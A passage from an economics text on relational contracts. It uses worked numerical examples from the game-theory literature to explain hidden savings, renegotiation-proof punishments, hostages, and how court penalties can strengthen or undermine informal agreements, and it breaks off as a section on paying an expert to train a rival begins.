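A risk-averse person values extra money less the more they already have, so paying a bonus today is no longer equivalent to paying it next year. Payments that motivate people also expose them to risk.

Thomas and Worrall (2014) considered two risk-averse partners whose output depends partly on luck, so each wants the other to share its losses. If the partners cannot achieve full efficiency, they keep one investment below the level that would maximise the surplus. This reduces what the other partner could seize and lets them share risk better. The surplus stays below its self-enforcing maximum even in the long run, and the terms continue to depend on past luck.

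Saving can make the terms change over time even without random shocks. Dilmé and Garrett (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, studied a risk-neutral principal who pays a risk-averse agent. The agent has a savings account, and both observe the agent's effort. If the two could commit to a contract, constant effort and consumption would be best, so risk aversion alone does not rule out stationary terms.

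Suppose the agent gains utility log c from consumption c and loses e²/2 from effort e, which produces e for the principal. Suppose also that the agent could consume 0.61 per period from interest on savings without working. The best contract then sets both effort and consumption to 1 in every period.

If the principal can see what the agent saves, constant pay of 0.39 supports this contract, and the principal will keep paying if δ is at least 0.39. If savings are hidden, constant pay does not work, because the agent could secretly save more from the start, work for a few periods and then stop. To prevent this, the principal has to delay some of the pay. At δ = 0.5, paying as early as possible while keeping the agent working means paying 0.34 in the first period, 0.41 in the second and 0.46 in the third, rising towards 0.5. Later work costs the principal more because the agent has already earned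 more and values additional pay less. The principal is most tempted to break the promise when pay is highest, so δ must now be at least 0.5.

Dilmé and Garrett's main results concern parties less patient than this and depend on whether the principal can see the agent's savings.

| If efficient effort is out of reach | Hidden savings | Visible savings |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Constant at first, then falls | Rises |
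| Pay | Eventually falls | Rises |
| Agent's savings | Eventually rise | Fall |
| Long run | Effort stays inefficiently low | Approaches efficiency |

With hidden savings, the rising cost of motivating the agent reduces the principal's future profit. Because the principal then has less to lose by breaking a promise, it can credibly promise only smaller payments, which motivate less effort and reduce profit further. The relationship deteriorates even though neither party has broken a promise or learned anything bad about the other.

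When savings are visible, the parties can agree that the agent will spend heavily at first. As the savings run down, leaving becomes less attractive and the agent will work harder for the same pay. The principal's profits rise, and the prospect of those profits makes larger payments credible even in the early periods. The agent's growing dependence on the job therefore makes the relationship more efficient. Dilmé and Garrett offer only anecdotal evidence for this, though they point to the legal scholars Henderson and Spindler, who argued in 2004 that social norms against saving make employees easier to motivate in a similar way.

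### When courts enforce some of the terms

Economists have often assumed that any court-enforceable terms in a relational contract are the same every period. Watson calls this restriction "unrealistically artificial". The parties could write a contract with one rule for this year and another for later years, and could rewrite it whenever both agree.

In *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*, Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020) found that the best contract of this kind is often semi-stationary, meaning it has special terms for the current period and different terms for all later periods. When the next period arrives, the parties renegotiate and sign the same contract again, so that period also gets the special terms and the terms written for later periods never take effect.

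In the main example, a manager can hire an outside monitor to check on a worker. High effort costs the worker 1/4 and is worth 1 to the manager. A monitor who detects shirking with probability μ costs μ/2. The manager and worker have equal bargaining power, and δ is 3/4.

If the contract has to fix one level of monitoring for all periods, the lowest that keeps the worker honest is about 0.53. Under the semi-stationary contract, the parties write down perfect monitoring for every later period but only 0.22 for the current one. The general formula for current monitoring is

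μ = (1/π) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × (β/(1 − β)),

where π is the worker's share of bargaining power and β is the cost of effort. Monitoring costs fall from about 0.27 to 0.11 per period.

The strict terms are useful because they determine what happens if the next negotiation fails. Under perfect monitoring, the manager can get high effort from a worker with a bad record while leaving that worker very little. A worker with a good record can expect a much better deal. This gap is the reward for good conduct, and the larger it is, the less monitoring the parties need now.

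Watson and colleagues suggest that this explains why many organisations have strict attendance rules but rarely apply them. This is plausible, but managers might also tolerate lateness because enforcing the rules is unpleasant or because the rules were badly drafted. The theory does not always predict this pattern either. In another of their examples, a worker has two tasks and a court can verify the output of only one, and under some conditions the parties never need to renegotiate the enforceable part of the contract.

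### When outcomes are private or the situation changes

If only the manager sees the output, and reporting low output saves the manager money, the manager will always report low output. To report honestly, the manager must also lose something when output is low, so a fine paid by the worker does not work. Levin found that the best contract then ends the relationship after poor performance. The terms stay the same while the relationship lasts, but the parties lose surplus when it ends. By contrast, in Halac's model, where the private information is about outside options, the terms can change as the agent learns how committed the principal is.

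Recurring changes in conditions weaken the case for stationary contracts less than lasting changes do. If a supplier's costs are high in some months and low in others, the parties can agree on one set of terms for high-cost months and another for low-cost months. In the final phase of Thomas and Worrall's contracts, the terms depend on current conditions but not on the date.

Teaching is different because each lesson permanently changes the situation. An expert who has taught a pupil half of a trade cannot sell that half to the pupil again. As the training goes on, the pupil gains less from staying and more from leaving, so the largest payment the pupil would honour also changes. The parties therefore cannot repeat the same plan every period, and need a schedule for how much to teach and pay at each stage. If a new pupil later takes over and the training begins again, the parties can repeat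 the whole schedule, which makes the contract stationary across generations.

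## What makes a punishment credible

Every contract described so far, whether its terms are constant or changing, depends on what the parties would do after a breach. Usually they would stop trading for good. The pooled incentive condition measures how much they would lose by stopping, but the threat doesn't deter a party who expects the other to back down. A punishment is credible if the punisher would be willing to carry it out after a breach.

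### A threat that fails

A chain store has the only shop in a town, and a local rival is thinking of opening another. The chain earns 10 if the rival stays out. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market and earn 5, or start a price war and earn nothing. The rival earns 4 from sharing and loses 1 in a price war.

The chain threatens a price war if the rival opens. If the rival believes the threat, it stays out and the chain never has to carry it out. Each side's strategy is then a best reply to the other's, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. But once the rival has opened, a price war costs the chain 5 and gains it nothing. Subgame perfection rules the threat out because it requires a best reply after every history, including the one in which the rival opens.

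Having more towns to defend does not make the threat credible if their number is known. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, explains that the threat fails in the last town, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. The workshops' cooperation would break down in the same way if they knew which month was the last. Economists call this the chain-store paradox, after a 1978 article by Reinhard Selten.

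The workshops' threat to send each other shoddy goods forever is subgame perfect, as is any return to the one-shot equilibrium. Lecture notes by Modica (2025) give the general proof. If the other players will repeat the one-shot equilibrium whatever happens, a player's choice today doesn't affect the future, so the best choice is the one-shot best reply.

### Why the worst equilibrium is enough

Going back to the one-shot equilibrium is not always the harshest credible punishment, however. In 1988 the economist Dilip Abreu proved that knowing each player's worst subgame perfect equilibrium is enough to determine what the players can sustain. If an agreement relies on different penalties for different offences, each penalty can be replaced with the offender's worst equilibrium, so "the punishment does not need to fit the crime" (Goldlücke and Kranz, 2013, *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts*).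 The players will carry out the new punishment because it is an equilibrium, and it deters every offence the old penalties deterred because it hurts the offender at least as much.

They illustrate this with an example from Abreu, in which two firms choose their output every month. The table lists firm 1's profit first, then firm 2's.

| | Firm 2: low | Firm 2: medium | Firm 2: high |
|---|---|---|---|
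| Firm 1: low | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| Firm 1: medium | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| Firm 1: high | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms want to keep output low and earn 10 each a month. A firm that cheats by producing a medium amount gains 5 that month. If both firms then return permanently to the one-shot equilibrium, in which each produces a medium amount, the cheat loses 3 a month. This threat deters cheating only if the discount factor δ is at least 5/8.

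A short, sharp punishment works better. For one month the cheat produces a medium amount and the victim a high amount, and then both return to low output. The cheat earns −4 that month instead of 10, a loss of 14, which is enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 5/14, or about 0.36. Either firm could do better that month by departing from the plan. The cheat could cut its losses by 4 and the victim could earn 2 more. Neither does so, because the firm that departed would then face the same punishment the following month. (Goldlücke and Kranz report that Abreu's own punishments support low output for any δ of at least 4/7. This one-month version works well below that.)

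No punishment could support low output if δ were below 1/3. A firm can always earn at least 0 by keeping its own output low, so it can never lose more than 10 a month.

### Severity, cost and use

How much a punishment hurts the offender is separate from how much it costs the punisher and from whether anyone ever carries it out. The next table compares three punishments for the firms at δ = 2/3, all severe enough to deter cheating. Each figure is the constant monthly profit worth as much as the firm's earnings from the start of the punishment onward. If nobody cheats, the figure is 10 for both firms.

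| Punishment | Offender | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Medium output by both forever | 7 | 7 |
| One month of high output by the victim, then low output by both | 5.33 | 8.33 |
| A fine of 7.5 paid to the victim, then low output by both | 7.5 | 12.5 |

Of the three punishments, the fine is the mildest for the offender and the only one that leaves the victim better off than before the breach. A victim is not necessarily more willing to impose a harsher punishment.

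When both parties see everything, they never have to use a punishment that deters breach, so even a ruinous one does them no harm. But if bad luck can look like a breach, as in Levin's model in which only the manager sees output, they will sometimes use the punishment when no one has breached, and the resulting losses become a regular part of the contract.

A punishment can also be costly to the punisher and still be subgame perfect. The victim in the second row gives up profit because it would otherwise be punished itself. A review of Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) points out that the usual proof of the folk theorem relies on this device. The device is logically consistent, but it requires the firm that cheated to punish its victim for being lenient.

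### The case for starting afresh

Subgame perfection requires only that neither party would abandon the punishment alone. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) objected that the parties would often abandon it together.

1. After a breach, the workshops can talk before they start the punishment.
2. The breach has not changed what they can earn in future, so the agreement they had before is still available.
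3. Sending shoddy goods forever would earn them 1 a month each, while the old agreement would earn them 3 each.
4. When both can gain by changing the plan, they will change it.
5. They will therefore forgive the breach. Both can foresee this, so cheating costs nothing, and the original agreement fails.

The conclusion undermines the second premise, because if the workshops would forgive every breach, the renewed agreement is no more self-enforcing than the old one, and they have nothing better to return to. The argument proves that they cannot consistently believe both that they will cooperate after a breach and that the fear of permanent punishment deters them from breaching, but it does not show which belief they would give up.

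Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that if the past never affected behaviour, there could be no threats and no cooperation. They take a middle position, in which the past can determine which plan the parties follow, but cannot make them follow one when both prefer another that they consider available. It is hard to say which plans those are. An agreement is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never prescribes a future that both parties like less than a future it prescribes in other circumstances. The workshops' trigger strategy fails this test because both workshops prefer the future it prescribes when nobody has cheated to the one it prescribes after cheating. *Strong* renegotiation-proofness also compares the agreement with every other agreement that passes the weak test. Strong perfection is stricter still and compares it with every subgame perfect equilibrium, including those that the parties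 would renegotiate.

Other economists reject the fourth premise. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Peter DeMarzo in which a social norm supports the original plan, and either party can insist on returning to it at any time. An offer of forgiveness is then worth little, because whoever makes it can withdraw it later.

### Punishments that the victim prefers

The best-known reply, van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986), rejects the third premise by constructing punishments from which the punisher always profits. In the workshops' case, the offender could send sound goods for a month while the victim sends shoddy ones, after which both cooperate again. The victim earns 5 that month instead of 3, so it has no reason to accept a fresh start. The offender earns 0. It could earn 1 by sending shoddy goods too, but its month of punishment would then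 start again.

One month of penance deters cheating if δ is at least 2/3, and less patient workshops need a longer penance. At δ = 0.5, the lowest value at which even permanent punishment works, they can toss a coin after each month to decide whether the penance continues. The offender's prospects are then exactly as bad as under shoddy goods forever, while the victim averages 4.33.

Joseph Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only the one-shot outcome would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme proved that sufficiently patient players can still sustain every outcome the folk theorem allows. Farrell and Maskin (1989) accepted the correction in a published reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, and noted that cooperation survives renegotiation for exactly the same discount factors that sustain it without renegotiation. They added that this is not true of most games.

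The prisoner's dilemma is unusual because the victim can gain from the same act that hurts the offender. Farrell and Maskin's general condition for patient players is that, for each player, some pair of actions must hold that player below the agreed payoff, even if the player makes the best reply, while giving the other at least the agreed payoff. (*A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017) found an error in their proof that this is sufficient and repaired it.)

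Two firms that compete on price have trouble meeting this condition. To hold down a rival's profit, a firm must charge a low price itself, and the rival can undercut it slightly and earn nearly all the profit available at that price. In Farrell and Maskin's example, the firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least about 32 per cent of it. If they choose quantities instead, each needs more than a ninth of the monopoly profit. If they could not renegotiate, patient firms could sustain any split that gave both something. In a variant of stone, paper, scissors in which both players lose a tie, renegotiation rules out everything except the one-shot equilibrium.

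### Keeping the trade and moving the gains

Money makes it easier to compensate the victim of a breach. Levin's 2003 article on stationary contracts also proposed that a breach should change who gets the surplus without changing the work.

In the earlier example of the buyer and supplier, performance is q = 1, the cost is 0.5, δ = 0.6 and the outside options are zero. They share the surplus of 0.5 equally. The table shows what each would earn per period after the supplier shirks.

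| After the supplier shirks | Supplier | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stop trading | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They keep trading and the buyer gets the whole surplus | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They start afresh with equal shares | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The supplier loses 0.25 per period, with a present value of 0.375, whether trade stops or the buyer takes the whole surplus. If the buyer withholds the bonus, the supplier gets the whole surplus from then on, and the buyer also loses 0.375. The bonus must therefore still lie between 0.125 and 0.375, and the pooled incentive condition is still 0.5 ≤ 0.75.

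Unlike a complete break, Levin's punishment keeps the total surplus at 0.5 after a breach. Both parties prefer a fresh start to a complete break, but they cannot both prefer it to Levin's punishment, because anything the offender regains comes from the victim. The unequal terms are also self-enforcing, because a buyer that cheats a supplier already under punishment loses the whole surplus to that supplier.

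MacLeod and Malcomson say in their retrospective that they did not see this solution when they wrote their 1989 article. They had used David Pearce's definition of renegotiation-proofness, which left only the two extreme contracts: an efficiency wage that gives the buyer no profit, or bonus pay that leaves the supplier no better off than elsewhere.

Goldlücke and Kranz extended the argument to any game in which two players both act and can pay each other. They proved that the players can reach every efficient subgame perfect outcome with one simple kind of contract. The players take the same actions every period. Whoever departs from them pays the other a fine, and both then carry on as before. If the offender refuses to pay, one period of harsh play follows, and then a fine that is no larger than the first. Such a contract can support given actions only if

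joint payoff from honesty ≥ (1 − δ) × (sum of cheating payoffs) + δ × (sum of worst payoffs).

This is the pooled incentive condition when both players can be tempted to act badly. For the two firms, it becomes 20 ≥ 30(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 1/3. Fines can therefore sustain cooperation for any δ down to 1/3, below which no punishment works. The harsh play must also be credible, but for these firms that requirement is easier to meet.

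Some real cartels have used compensation of this kind. Goldlücke and Kranz cite research by Joseph Harrington on cartels that required members who broke the agreement to buy goods from a competitor or hand over a valuable customer. A price war would have hurt every member, so they would all have been tempted to call it off.

### What happens when the offender will not pay

A fine still needs a threat to enforce it. At δ = 2/3, the fine for cheating was 7.5. Suppose that if the offender refuses to pay, the victim produces a high amount for a month while the offender produces a low amount, and the fine remains due. The victim earns 7 that month and expects a fine worth 5 today, for a total of 12, which is more than the 10 it would get from a simple pardon.

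But the offender can offer more than a pardon. It can propose that both keep output low this month and that it pay a fine of 9 next month. The victim then gets 16 in present value instead of 12, and the offender gets 4 instead of −5. Both gain, so they agree. The deal replaces a payment of 7.5 with one worth only 6 today, so no offender would ever pay on time.

Levin avoids this problem by assuming that the parties renegotiate only at the start of a period, before payments are due. If they can also renegotiate after a missed payment, whether cooperation survives depends on the game. Goldlücke and Kranz found that no collusion between these two firms survives under strong perfection. The simple buyer–supplier relationship does survive, because only the supplier has work to do, and so does the workshops' cooperation if the workshops can pay each other.

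The weaker tests also have odd implications. In one prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.3, Goldlücke and Kranz found that the players could pass the weak test by each destroying some money every period. This makes normal relations less attractive, so the punisher is less eager to return to them. People seem very unlikely to protect an agreement this way, and Goldlücke and Kranz accept that such equilibria may look implausible.

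Van Damme's punishment does not require money, but the offender must be able to compensate the victim through its actions in the game. The other two replies require that the parties can pay and that a unit of money is worth the same to both. Baliga and Evans (2000) showed in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* that strongly renegotiation-proof equilibria exist if the players are patient enough and have enough wealth to transfer. MacLeod and Malcomson warn that there may be no renegotiation-proof equilibrium if one party is risk-averse.

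### If the parties fail to agree

All these tests assume that the parties will find and adopt a plan that is better for both whenever one exists, but none describes how they bargain. Miller and Watson model the bargaining explicitly in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*. At the start of every period, the parties negotiate over what to do and who pays whom. If they fail to agree, no money changes hands, and they may behave wastefully until they next negotiate. If they agree, they choose the best plan available and divide the gain over disagreement according to fixed bargaining weights. The cooperation they can sustain therefore depends on how they would behave if they disagreed.

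In an example by Watson, a worker can choose a project that produces a joint gain of 8 per period. Even with the pay that a court can enforce, the project leaves the worker 9 worse off than doing nothing, so the manager has to make up the difference later. If the whole future surplus can serve as the reward, the worker will choose the project only if 9 ≤ 8δ/(1 − δ), which requires a discount factor δ of at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

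With bargaining, the manager can refuse to pay when the reward is due. The worker would respond by doing nothing that period, which would waste the gain of 8, so the two come to terms. But the worker obtains only a share π of the surplus, where π is the worker's bargaining weight. A worker who shirked last period gets nothing. In that case a failed negotiation would lead to efficient work on terms that leave the worker no gain, so the worker has no bargaining leverage. The reward for good conduct is the gap between these two outcomes, and the condition becomes

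9 ≤ 8πδ/(1 − δ).

| Worker's bargaining weight π | Lowest δ that supports the efficient project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 0 | none |

In the basic model, the parties can choose any division of the surplus that gives the right incentives. Here bargaining power limits that choice, and a manager with too much bargaining power cannot make a credible promise.

Miller and Watson defend wasteful disagreement by pointing to strikes and lockouts. These are good evidence that people in a dispute sometimes destroy value, but they do not confirm the model, in which the parties always agree and strikes never happen. Miller and Watson expect that explaining real strikes would require something more, such as overoptimism or private information.

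The results also depend on the theory of bargaining. Watson describes models in which behaviour during a disagreement cannot depend on who did what in the past, so the parties have to rely on punishing the whole group, perhaps with the help of an institution. In a model by Mikhail Safronov and Bruno Strulovici, a party may suffer for merely proposing an improvement, which makes renegotiation less of a danger and allows a wider range of outcomes. In *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2025), Safronov proposed a bargaining procedure that leads to an essentially unique outcome for a class of two-player games. Each party's payoff is proportional to what it could gain by departing from cooperation, a prediction that experimenters could test.

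In *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Hold-up*, Goldlücke and Kranz (2022) raise a further problem with their earlier approach. When decisions have lasting effects, even a renegotiation-proof agreement can fail to account for how today's choices will change the parties' bargaining positions. Fear of such a change may have kept Fisher Body from building its plant in Flint. Goldlücke and Kranz therefore propose a model in which the parties repeatedly negotiate their future conduct.

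## Penalties on default and why a small one can support much trade

The punishments described so far all work through the relationship itself, so they do not help two parties who will deal only once, and they do little for parties who care little about the future. Such parties can still cooperate if a defaulter suffers some other loss, called the penalty on default, F.

### Where a penalty can come from

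Penalties differ in who has to establish that someone has defaulted.

| Penalty | Who must establish the default | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court damages | A judge | Suing is expensive, and courts limit the amount |
| A deposit or hostage | Whoever holds it | The holder may invent a default |
| The cost of leaving or of finding a new partner | The other party, who must notice the default and end the relationship | It also falls on people who have done nothing wrong |
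| A loss that non-performance causes by itself | Nobody | The parties cannot choose its size |

Courts are poor at imposing small penalties. MacLeod points out that a right to compensation is effective only if the award exceeds the cost of collecting it. A buyer is unlikely to sue over a $100 defect but may well sue over a $10,000 one.

Very large penalties fail in court because judges routinely strike down agreed damages that look like punishment instead of compensation, as Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) explain in *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*. This limit matters most when the buyer does not know the seller's costs. A high-cost seller can then pose as a low-cost one, collect generous payments for a while, and then default. To prevent this, the buyer must delay some of the payment and start with small orders.

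In this literature, a hostage is anything valuable that a party puts at risk to make its promise believable. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) contrasts such commitments, which support exchange, with the threats that rivals make against each other. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) gives a simple model of a single deal in which one party must trust the other. The trusted party can first post a hostage, which it loses only if it abuses the trust. It will then behave honestly if the hostage is worth more to it than what it would gain by cheating. In the component example, the buyer saves 4 by withholding the bonus, so a hostage worth more than 4 to the buyer would make even a single deal possible. The hostage need not be worth anything to the supplier.

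Only some hostages need a court to enforce them. Raub's main example is an employer who is about to pay for an employee's training. The employee can sign a contract to repay part of the cost if they leave early, which a court would have to enforce. Or the employee can buy a house near the job, so that leaving would mean paying to move again. But buying a house is expensive even for an employee who stays.

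Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, gives three reasons why a cash deposit may not be enough as a hostage, although money seems the obvious choice because the deposit can be any size. A supplier who holds the deposit may provoke the buyer into cancelling, may exaggerate how much it has invested on the buyer's behalf, and can haggle over the gaps that the contract will have. A hostage that only the giver values removes the temptation to invent a default. For the same reason, a king who loves two daughters equally and needs only to prove that he is reliable should hand over as a hostage the one the other side would less like to keep.

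Investments can also serve as hostages. Williamson quotes Benjamin Klein's example of a franchisor that makes franchisees rent the land under their outlets on short leases. A franchisee who cheats on quality loses the lease and any part of the investment that cannot be moved.

Whoever holds the security must be willing to carry out the penalty if the other party defaults. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England held the young William Marshal as security for a promise by the boy's father. The father broke the promise anyway because he did not value the boy enough, and the king would not carry out the threat.

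A cost of leaving the relationship is a less dramatic penalty. MacLeod and Malcomson recall that MacLeod became interested in such costs after a lecture on worker-run firms, which seemed vulnerable to members leaving. Successful cooperatives turned out to have some cost of exit, and MacLeod later proved in a repeated game that cooperation requires one. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the cost of leaving is unemployment.

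Unlike severance pay, the cost of a search strengthens an agreement, because nobody receives it. (If the outside options already allow for that cost, adding it to F would count it twice.)

Where people can change partners freely, a cheat can promise to cooperate, exploit one partner and move on to the next. Carmichael and MacLeod found in 1997 that an exchange of gifts at the start of each relationship can prevent this. The gift has to cost the giver more than it is worth to the recipient, since otherwise the two gifts would cancel out. Honest partners bear this loss only once, while a cheat bears it again with every new partner. In their evolutionary model, cooperation is then the only stable outcome.

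Finally, some failures directly harm the party that fails. A farmer who neglects a drainage ditch may flood his own field as well as his neighbour's, whether or not anyone can prove the neglect. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (Kuang, Liu and Wei, 2025) includes a loss of this kind, the catch-up cost that a firm must itself pay to qualify a successor whom its expert has not fully trained.

### The pooled condition with a penalty

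Let F_B be what the buyer loses, apart from future trade, by withholding the bonus. Let F_S be what the supplier loses by failing to perform. The buyer will pay the bonus if

b ≤ F_B + δB/(1 − δ),

and the supplier will perform if

c(q) ≤ b + F_S + δ(S − B)/(1 − δ).

Adding the two and writing F for F_B + F_S gives

c(q) ≤ F + δS/(1 − δ).

As with the future gains, only the sum of the penalties matters, so a penalty on the buyer alone can be enough. Martimort and colleagues derive a similar condition that the benefits of future trade plus the damages for breach by either side must outweigh the temptation to breach.

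### A penalty of 0.01 in a single deal

Two parties who deal only once have no future trade to lose, so the condition is c(q) ≤ F. If performance is worth q and costs q²/2, as in the earlier example, and outside options are zero, a penalty of 0.01 supports performance of √0.02, or about 0.14. The work costs 0.01 and is worth about 0.14, so the parties gain about 0.13, which is 13 times the penalty.

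The gain is so large because the first bit of work costs almost nothing but is worth as much as any other. The ratio of gain to penalty falls as the penalty grows. A penalty of 0.1 supports performance of about 0.45 and a gain of 0.35, which is only three and a half times the penalty. The efficient level of 1 requires a penalty of 0.5, and the gain is then also 0.5.

A fixed cost can wipe out this advantage. If the supplier must also spend 0.02 on setting up the job, and saves that money by defaulting, the temptation to default is at least 0.02 however little work the parties agree on, so a penalty of 0.01 supports no trade. A fixed cost that the parties pay beforehand can also prevent trade. If drafting the agreement costs 0.15, the penalty still deters default, but a gain of 0.13 does not justify the drafting.

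### How trade adds to the penalty

A penalty can support more trade when the deal is repeated. Suppose each unit is worth 1 and costs the supplier k to make, so q units are worth q and cost kq. Outside options are again zero. Each extra unit raises the temptation to default by k and the present value of future gains by δ(1 − k)/(1 − δ). When δ is below k, the temptation rises faster, so without a penalty the parties cannot trade at all, even in small quantities.

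With a penalty the condition is

kq ≤ F + δ(1 − k)q/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

q ≤ F(1 − δ)/(k − δ).

For k = 0.6, δ = 0.5 and F = 1, the parties can trade 5 units per period. The supplier could save 3 by making nothing, but the parties would then lose the penalty of 1 and a future surplus of 2 per period, which is worth 2 today at this δ.

By itself, a penalty of 1 would support only 1.67 units, which cost 1 to make. But if the parties expect to trade 1.67 units every period, they also have a surplus of 0.67 per period to lose. The two losses together can outweigh a temptation of 1.67, which is the cost of 2.78 units. Trading 2.78 units raises the surplus to 1.11, which makes 3.52 units possible. Each round adds two-thirds as much as the one before, and the total approaches 5. (These are steps in the reasoning. The parties can trade 5 units from the first period.)

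The size of this effect depends heavily on how close δ is to k. In the next table, k stays at 0.6 and the penalty at 1.

| Discount factor δ | Units per period | Surplus per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 9 | 3.6 |
| 0.59 | 41 | 16.4 |

When δ is 0.6 or higher, the parties do not need a penalty, and only the supplier's capacity limits trade. Capacity can also be the limit at a lower δ. If δ is 0.5 and the supplier can make at most 4 units, a penalty of 0.8 is enough to support trade in all 4, and a larger penalty would not increase trade.

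The agreements in the bottom rows are fragile, because the more trade a small penalty supports, the more of that trade depends on the parties' beliefs about the future. Suppose the parties agree on 9 units at a δ of 0.55, and δ then falls to 0.5 because the product line has become more likely to close. The temptation is 5.4 but the loss from a breach is now only 4.6, so the agreement fails.

The effect of a small penalty also depends on the cost per unit being constant. If the cost is instead q²/2 and δ is 0.4, the parties can sustain performance of 0.8 without any penalty, and a penalty of 0.01 raises it only to 0.81. A small penalty helps most when the parties have little other reason to perform.

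### When better courts destroy the agreement

These calculations assume that the offender gains nothing more from trade after a breach. But if a court imposes the penalty, the parties can still make one-off deals under the same penalty after a breach, either with each other or with someone else.

This removes the whole multiplier from the example with constant costs. Single deals support 1.67 units and a surplus of 0.67 per period, so the parties now lose only the surplus above 0.67 after a breach. The relationship can then sustain at most 1.67 units, the same as single deals. This problem does not arise if the penalty is a forfeited hostage and the offender has nothing left to pledge.

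Introducing a penalty can make the parties worse off if they could manage without one. The next table uses a cost of q²/2 and a δ of 0.4.

| Court penalty F | Best performance if trade ends after a breach | Best performance if the parties go back to single deals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.4 |
| 0.32 | 1 | 0.8 |

In the last column, a penalty of 0.08 halves performance because it makes breaking the informal agreement tolerable but is too small to replace it. The penalty has to reach 0.32 before the parties do as well as they did without a court.

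Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, used a model of bonus pay to prove that good enough formal contracts can make every informal contract impossible, including those that would otherwise have been fully efficient.

In their model, a firm and a worker can both see what the worker contributes, but a court can verify only a cruder measure. Paying for the crude measure distorts the work. Sears, for example, paid mechanics according to the profits on repairs, and the mechanics talked customers into repairs they did not need. The firm can offer an enforceable bonus on the crude measure, a discretionary bonus on the true contribution, or both. If it withholds the discretionary bonus, it can never credibly promise one again. But the worker will still accept the enforceable bonus, so the firm can carry on with that if it is profitable.

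Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), an earlier working paper version of the article, has a numerical example with an interest rate of 8 per cent. The table applies its formulas to measures of different quality. Distortion is the variance in how strongly the crude measure responds to useful work, and a perfect measure has a distortion of zero. A discretionary bonus of 1 would be fully efficient.

| Distortion of the verifiable measure | Discretionary bonus | Firm's profit per period |
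|---|---|---|
| No verifiable measure | 0.69 | 0.056 |
| 3.17 | 0.74 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.053 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.063 |

A measure with a distortion of 0.92 cuts the firm's profit by more than half, even though the firm doesn't have to use it. Profit falls because the worker knows the firm could use the measure after breaking its promise.

A poor performance measure can help support a discretionary bonus. When the measure's distortion exceeds about 3.17, a firm using only the enforceable bonus would lose money, so a firm that broke its promise would have to shut down. Improving the measure within that range makes the relationship more valuable without giving the firm a fallback, so the discretionary bonus can rise.

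The harmful case therefore depends on the formal contract still working after the informal one has collapsed. Baker and colleagues doubt that it always would. Piece rates usually rely on an understanding that the firm will not cut the rate once workers speed up, and workers may not trust a firm that has just cheated them to keep to it. If they don't, the firm has no workable formal contract to fall back on, and the harm disappears.

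Formal and informal pay can coexist. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, combined piece rates with a bonus based on managers' opinions of each worker, and in a typical year the bonus made up half of a worker's pay. We cannot tell from this example whether the piece rates strengthened or weakened the company's promise to pay the bonus.

### Short contracts with lopsided later terms

Parties can also use formal terms for later periods to shape what happens after a breach, as the manager and worker do in Watson and colleagues' monitoring example.

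Kostadinov (2021), in *Renegotiation of long-term contracts as part of an implicit agreement*, found that such terms can support fully efficient outcomes however impatient the parties are, as long as the discount factor δ is positive. In his model, a risk-neutral principal employs a risk-averse agent. Both see the agent's effort, but a court can verify only output. Every period they sign a two-period contract with sensible pay for the current period and very unequal pay for the next. When the next period arrives, they replace the contract with a new one of the same kind, so the unequal pay never takes effect.

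A simple case shows why unequal pay is a strong threat. Suppose the agent's utility is the logarithm of pay, and high and low output are equally likely. The later terms pay 100 for high output and 0.0001 for low output. Average pay is about 50, but the agent's average utility is −2.3, which is lower than the utility of 0 from a certain payment of 1. Adding a discretionary bonus of 1 to the low payment raises the agent's average utility to +2.3 and costs the principal only 0.5 on average.

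The agent's payoff from refusing a new contract therefore depends on whether both sides expect that bonus. If the agent shirked last period, both expect no bonus, so the agent has to accept a poor offer. If the principal broke a promise, both expect the bonus, so the agent can hold out for a very generous offer. The same written terms can thus punish either side. More unequal pay makes the punishment harsher, which compensates for a low δ.

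Kostadinov also proved that neither one-period contracts nor longer contracts that the parties never rewrite can achieve this when the parties are very impatient. His result requires an agent for whom very low pay is disastrous, a high enough limit on salaries, and a principal who cannot escape the contract. The last requirement is the least plausible, because a firm that owes ruinous salaries can usually close. When Kostadinov let the principal shut down, full efficiency was again generally impossible, because neither side could end up with less than its outside option.

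## An expert paid to train a future rival, with no end date

Training is hard to sustain through a relational contract because a teacher cannot sell the same lesson twice. It is harder still if training hurts the teacher, as it may when a senior employee trains a junior who later takes over some of the work. Kuang and colleagues studied how a firm can pay an expert to train such a rival when no court can enforce the deal. In their baseline model, the expert never retires, so the catch-up cost does not apply and a party that defaults loses only future dealings.

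### The model

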